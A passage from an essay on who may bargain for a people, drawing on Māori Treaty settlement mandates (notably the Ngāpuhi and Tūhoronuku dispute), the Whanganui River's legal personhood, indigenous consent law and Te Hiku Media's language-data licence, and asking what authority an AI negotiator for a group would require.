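The council's power to bind people who join later is useful to the company but dangerous to Ines. Someone who moves to the village can read the contract first and decide to live elsewhere, but Ines will be born under it. Habermas suggests that the descendants of a constitution's founders implicitly agree to continue the founders' project. This is plausible as long as they can amend the constitution, but Ines's generation could not undo a completed sale of the shrine.

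The council can properly bargain for the living, including for Elena's wish that the festival continue. It can also choose terms that later villagers can reopen, such as a 20-year lease instead of a sale. But to give up the festival permanently on behalf of people who do not yet exist, it needs some authority to represent them, and its long existence does not give it that authority.

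## Who may bargain for a people, a language or a river?

Before a council can bargain for a group's living members, let alone for people born later, someone has to establish that it represents the group. Governments face this problem whenever they negotiate with an indigenous people, and some have written rules for it. Nobody wrote those rules with AI in mind, so we can only infer what they would require of an AI that spoke for a group.

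### How a group gets a mandate in New Zealand

Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. The Crown, which in New Zealand now means the government, later broke the treaty, often by taking land. Today it negotiates settlements with Māori groups for wrongs it committed before 21 September 1992. Most of these groups are iwi (tribes) or collections of hapū, the smaller kin groups that make up an iwi and often have their own leaders and history.

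*Mandating Matters* explains that an individual may start this process by registering a claim with the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty. But an individual can't finish it, because the Crown negotiates with larger groupings, whose representatives must hold a deed of mandate. The compensation belongs to the group, just as the Black Hills award belongs to the Sioux tribes.

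Te Tari Whakatau, the government's settlement office, sets out the current rules in its guide *Large natural groups and mandating*. The Crown strongly prefers to deal with "large natural groups", whose members share interests such as common ancestry or history. The office argues that the same government act often harmed many people in one district, that a joint settlement is more likely to last, and that some kinds of redress work only for a large group. It adds that large groups make negotiations cheaper and easier to manage for both sides.

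The process has five main steps:

1. People who want to represent a group write a strategy that defines who belongs, which claims they want to settle and how members will decide. The office publishes a summary for 21 days and invites objections.
2. Members hold meetings and then choose. The Crown recommends a ballot, but some groups have decided hapū by hapū or through a tribal parliament.
3. The representatives write a deed of mandate, the public comments again, and two ministers decide whether to recognise it. Getting this far typically takes 12 to 18 months.
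4. The representatives negotiate a draft settlement, which contains the Crown's final offer, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Public sector arrangements for fulfilling settlements*.
5. Members vote on the draft, and also on the body that will look after the money and land. Parliament then passes a law to put the settlement into effect.

A mandate therefore only allows its holders to negotiate a draft. It doesn't give them control of the assets, and they can lose the mandate during talks. They have to show regularly that members still support them, and talks stop if they can't. Opponents can make submissions, use any process in the deed for removing representatives, or complain to the Tribunal. A mandate needs no fixed level of support, so ministers weigh the evidence case by case. If most members approve but one hapū objects, ministers may recognise the mandate with conditions.

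The Crown has a conflict of interest because it decides whether to recognise the people who will bargain against it. The Tribunal provides an independent check, but it can usually only recommend a remedy.

### 5,210 votes for a tribe of 125,000

Ngāpuhi, in the far north, are the country's largest iwi, with more than 125,000 people in the 2013 census. In 2011 Tūhoronuku, a body the tribe's council had set up, asked adult members for a mandate to settle all Ngāpuhi claims together. According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *The Ngāpuhi Mandate Inquiry Report* (2015), about 60,000 people could vote, but Tūhoronuku had addresses for only 29,289 of them. Roughly 6,800 voted and 5,210 said yes, about three quarters of the voters but less than 9% of those eligible.

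Two years later, 3,505 submissions on a revised plan arrived on time, and 63% of them opposed it. The Crown recognised the mandate anyway in February 2014. Claimants representing 15 groups, mostly hapū or alliances of hapū, went to the Tribunal.

Tūhoronuku and the Crown relied on one person, one vote. Their supporters wanted to include the many Ngāpuhi who live in cities or overseas, and regarded the claimants as a loud minority. The claimants replied that hapū are the building blocks of Ngāpuhi and have always made important decisions by talking face to face until they agree. They believed a majority of individuals could not commit a hapū that had never consented.

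Counting votes by hapū instead of by person can reverse the result. In an invented example, five large hapū have 7,000 voters each and 105 smaller ones share 25,000. If 90% of voters in the large hapū say yes and everyone else says no, the proposal passes with 52.5% of the vote, although 105 of the 110 hapū reject it unanimously.

The Tribunal mostly agreed with the claimants. It found that the Crown had a duty to protect the right of hapū to decide who would negotiate for them, and had failed in that duty because it lacked clear evidence that hapū supported the mandate. But it rejected the claimants' accusation that ministers had made up their minds in advance, and it accepted that Ngāpuhi broadly wanted a settlement.

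The structure of Tūhoronuku made this worse. Each of the 110 listed hapū could appoint a spokesperson, and the spokespeople chose 15 of the 22 board members from among themselves. Only a minority of hapū had taken part by the time of the hearings, yet their spokespeople had filled all 15 seats. Leaving was also impractical, because a hapū would have had to notify and consult the entire Ngāpuhi community. A few hundred people might have needed to contact more than 100,000.

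According to *Protecting hapū rangatiratanga* (2015), a law journal's summary, the Tribunal recommended that the Crown pause rather than start again, so that each hapū could decide whether to stay and whether to confirm or replace its spokesperson. The Crown had argued that letting hapū leave would undermine the mandate. The Tribunal replied that few would leave if hapū support was as strong as the Crown claimed.

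Personal delegates could have greatly improved the 2011 vote by reaching members who had moved, explaining the proposal and raising the turnout. But the hapū objected to counting individuals at all, so a perfect count of all 60,000 would not have satisfied them. Software could count votes by hapū just as easily, and could require a majority in every hapū. It still could not decide which count was right, and it would not replace the face-to-face discussion that the claimants considered part of making a decision.

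Moving the decision to smaller groups doesn't guarantee agreement either. Ngāti Kuta, Ngāti Manu me ngā Hapū Rīriki, a grouping now seeking its own mandate, says some of its hapū belonged to an alliance that opposed Tūhoronuku. Two of these hapū left the alliance in 2014 because they disagreed with it about the authority of hapū, and a third had already left.

### From one mandate to several

In 2016, the *Maranga Mai Final Report* proposed to "evolve the mandate", with changes to hapū representation and a way to withdraw. The Crown gave up on a single mandate in 2019. Ngāpuhi hapū now form their own groupings, each seeking a mandate. The government expects six to eight groupings, according to Te Tari Whakatau's status page, *Ngā hapū o Ngāpuhi*, though the minister responsible counted ten groups in June 2026 (Te Ao Māori News, *Goldsmith rejects claims Crown-Māori relations are worsening*,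 2026). The status page lists only one recognised mandate so far. Two other groupings have approved strategies but have not begun their deeds.

The government still prefers large groups but has changed how it applies that preference. Te Tari Whakatau's *Healing the past, building a future* (2025), the official guide to settlements, has updated sections on large groups and mandates. The Crown now expects a deed to let hapū withdraw if that fits the group's customs.

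Hapū are still waiting for a settlement, but the Crown returned Kororipo Pā, a historic site, to one of them in January 2026, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Ngāpuhi economic future in focus as Treaty settlement remains unresolved* (2026). The Crown also owns an investment fund that is building up assets for a future Ngāpuhi settlement. With the fund, Ngāpuhi lose less by taking time over a mandate, because some of the money can grow before anyone has the authority to accept it.

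Parliament could still cut the process short. Shane Jones, a New Zealand First minister, promised that within 100 days of returning to government, his party would pass a law forcing a single commercial settlement on Ngāpuhi. In Te Ao Māori News' *Iwi chairs set clear expectations for incoming government* (2026), the chair of the tribe's council says that Ngāpuhi have waited long enough but asks politicians to listen to them. Under the existing plan, the groupings negotiate money and commercial assets together, so the law would mainly remove the need for their agreement.

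A poll suggests that this would be unpopular. *Tai Tokerau demands constitutional recognition for He Whakaputanga* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports a survey of 500 voters in the northern Māori electorate. When asked whether Ngāpuhi should settle now, even if that meant one centralised financial settlement, 28% said yes and 50% said no. However, the survey sampled voters in the electorate, not Ngāpuhi members or their hapū.

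The Tribunal's role as an independent check is also in doubt. According to Te Ao Māori News' *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom* (2026), the ACT party wants to stop the Tribunal from reviewing current government conduct, and New Zealand First wants to abolish it and send complaints about present policy to the Ministry of Māori Development. That ministry helps to assess mandates, so a hapū disputing a mandate could have to complain to an office that had helped approve it. It was unclear whether any of this would happen at the start of December 2026, when neither main bloc had a majority after the November election, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power*.

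### A settlement on the Whanganui, and a river that owns its bed

Farther south, the process has produced a settlement for the hapū around Whanganui city. Parliament passed the settlement law on 3 September 2026 after nine years of negotiations, according to the government announcement reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Crown settles with Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui* (2026). The hapū receive $30 million in financial and commercial redress, $15.5 million to revive their culture, and 27 culturally significant sites.

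They were the last of four large natural groups in the Whanganui region to settle. This shows that dividing a region into several groups can work, which is mildly encouraging for Ngāpuhi. But the government that announced the deal has good reason to present it as a success, and Ngāpuhi's size and number of hapū make their situation harder.

None of the four groups received the Whanganui River as part of its land settlement, because the Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 had already dealt with it separately. The Act recognises the river as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, including its physical and spiritual elements. It makes this whole, called Te Awa Tupua, a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court. The Supreme Court of India refused to recognise the birthplace at Ayodhya as a legal person, partly because nobody could say where it ended. New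 Zealand's Parliament could define the river's extent in a statute and specify in advance how its new status would affect other people's rights.

Two people act for the river in an office called Te Pou Tupua. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, the Crown nominates the other, and both must act in the river's interests rather than represent whoever nominated them. The first pair, Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, took office in 2017. An advisory group supports the office, and a larger strategy group of iwi, councils, businesses, recreational users and conservation interests plans for the river's health. The settlement provided $80 million for the Whanganui iwi and a $30 million fund for the river.

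The Act gave the river the parts of its bed that the Crown owned, and the guardians cannot sell them. It did not give the river ownership of the water or the fish. Private owners kept their parts of the bed, and the public kept its right to use the river. Existing permits also stayed in force, so a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the headwaters. The guardians have influenced decisions more than they have blocked them. Te Pūwaha, the rebuilding of Whanganui's port, adopted the values that the Act lists for the river.

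The arrangement is useful for thinking about AI guardians because the river has no preferences that anyone could learn by interviewing it. Its guardians work from a short list of values in the Act and from the knowledge of people who live beside it. An AI could help them by tracking water quality or reading permit applications. If an AI replaced them, someone would still have to choose its instructions, and the iwi and the Crown would probably want to share that choice, as they now share the nomination of guardians.

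### Consent according to whose customs?

In September 2007 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which sets a standard called free, prior and informed consent. People must agree without pressure, before a project begins, and knowing what it will involve. Under Article 32, governments should seek this consent for projects that affect indigenous land by consulting each people "through their own representative institutions".

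The Declaration isn't a treaty, and lawyers disagree about how much of a veto it gives. Article 32 calls for governments to consult *in order to obtain* consent, which could mean only that they must sincerely try to get it. Article 10 is stricter and rules out moving people from their land without their agreement.

Two months later, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the idea more legal force in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the forest. They hold their territory in common, with rights divided among clans. Suriname had let companies log and mine there, and its law did not recognise the Saramaka people as an owner of property.

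The Court held that the Saramaka had a communal right to property. Suriname could allow some projects on their land, but it had to let them take part in the decision, share the benefits reasonably with them, and have independent experts assess the potential damage first. For large projects with a major impact on the territory, it also had to obtain their consent "according to their customs and traditions". Consultation had to begin early in the planning, and the Saramaka had to know about the risks to their health and environment.

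Suriname objected that the people who brought the case had not consulted the gaa'man, the Saramaka's paramount leader. The Court let them proceed because a group may bring a human rights complaint without its leader's permission. In a further ruling in 2008, the Court said that the Saramaka, not the state, must decide who represents them in each consultation over a project such as a mine. As in New Zealand, complaining on a people's behalf takes much less authority than agreeing to a settlement for them.

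Suppose a mining company contacted a delegate for every Saramaka adult and 90% of the delegates accepted its offer. The company would have chosen how the decision was made and who made it, but the Court left those choices to the Saramaka. If the Saramaka themselves chose to decide through delegates, the same 90% might count as consent. They might also limit delegates to passing on information while clan leaders decided, or exclude them altogether.

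Deferring to a people's customs may leave women or younger members with little say, and outsiders who insist on individual votes may be trying to protect them. New Zealand's compromise is to respect a group's customs as far as possible while requiring that all adult members have a chance to take part. But the Ngāpuhi case shows how easily that requirement can override custom.

### A language as training data

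Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five iwi in the far north, has tried to act as guardian of the Māori language, which has no gaa'man or deed of mandate. In 2018 it asked speakers to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech-recognition software for Māori.

Companies wanted Māori recordings too, and one American firm offered to pay individual speakers by the hour. Each speaker could reasonably accept, because her voice was hers to record. But recordings from enough speakers would let a firm build and sell Māori-language products without asking any Māori community. These offers closely resemble the road company's 1,000 separate offers, except that a few hundred willing speakers are enough and the firm can do without the rest.

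Te Hiku refused to sell its collection and wrote a licence based on kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it. Outsiders need permission to use it, and the benefits should go back to the people it came from. An ordinary open-source licence would have let anyone use the recordings, and Te Hiku thought large companies would gain far more from this than most Māori speakers could.

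A licence only binds people who get the data under it, so it can't stop a company from collecting Māori speech from public websites or speakers from selling their own recordings. Te Hiku's authority is also partial, since its five iwi are a small part of the Māori population and Māori speakers as a whole never voted to appoint it. That matters less for guarding data than for selling it. If Te Hiku refuses an offer, other speakers can still make their own arrangements, but an exclusive sale in the name of the whole language would need a much wider mandate.

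Te Hiku's software works in the language but does not represent anyone. Habermolt, a public website whose agents debate for their users, comes closer to a collective voice, but its statements bind nobody. The plan to extend the Habermas Machine to 1,000 residents is still a proposal. None of these projects has authorized an AI to negotiate for a people and sign agreements in its name.

### What an AI would need before it could sign

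An AI that negotiated for a group would need what human representatives need, starting with a list of members. Tūhoronuku had no address for half of its voters, a problem that personal delegates could largely solve. Delegates could also handle overlapping memberships, which are common because a Māori person may descend from several hapū and belong to more than one settlement. But they can't decide a disputed case, such as that of someone whose family records are missing, without a rule that the group has already accepted. Article 33 of the UN Declaration leaves membership to each people, so each needs a body to maintain the roll and hear appeals.

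Delegates can give the mandate, provided the group has agreed to decide that way. They could collect approvals from each hapū in an afternoon, with conditions attached. A deed mandating an AI negotiator would have to state whom the AI represented, which claims it could discuss, who could instruct it and how changes to it would be handled. When the Crown recognised Tūhoronuku in 2014, every seat on its new board was empty, so Ngāpuhi could not know who would speak for them. Members who approve an AI negotiator would face a similar problem if its provider could replace the underlying model the following month. Someone other than the provider should test the new version and decide whether the old mandate still applies.

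Ratification suits personal delegates best. The bargaining is over by then, and each member only has to accept or reject a final offer. Few members have a lawyer to explain what a long legal document would mean for their own family and hapū, but a delegate could do it. Members should probably cast their own votes, because this is their last chance to correct a negotiator who misunderstood them. The group also needs someone it trusts to announce the result, but that person could step down afterwards.

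Limits on sale need something more permanent than a pact among delegates, which would not automatically bind members' heirs. The Whanganui riverbed is safer because a statute forbids its sale and two guardians can defend it in court, although Parliament can amend the statute. New Zealand also keeps negotiators away from the assets by giving the money and land to a separate body that members have approved. The same precaution would be sensible for an AI, so that if it made a bad bargain it could not also spend the proceeds.

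Delegates would make it very easy to remove a representative, perhaps too easy. To replace a hapū's spokesperson under the Tūhoronuku rules, 90 adult members had to apply in writing, at least 60 had to attend a meeting, and 75% of those present had to vote for the change. The Tribunal thought this too onerous. Delegates could gather 90 applications in a minute, but if they could dismiss a negotiator that quickly, the Crown would have little reason to make concessions to someone who might soon be replaced. The group would probably want to keep a notice period, such as the 21 days in the Tūhoronuku rules, even though delegates could act sooner. If the representative were itself an AI, dismissing it would work only if someone else could cancel its access and tell the other side to stop dealing with it.
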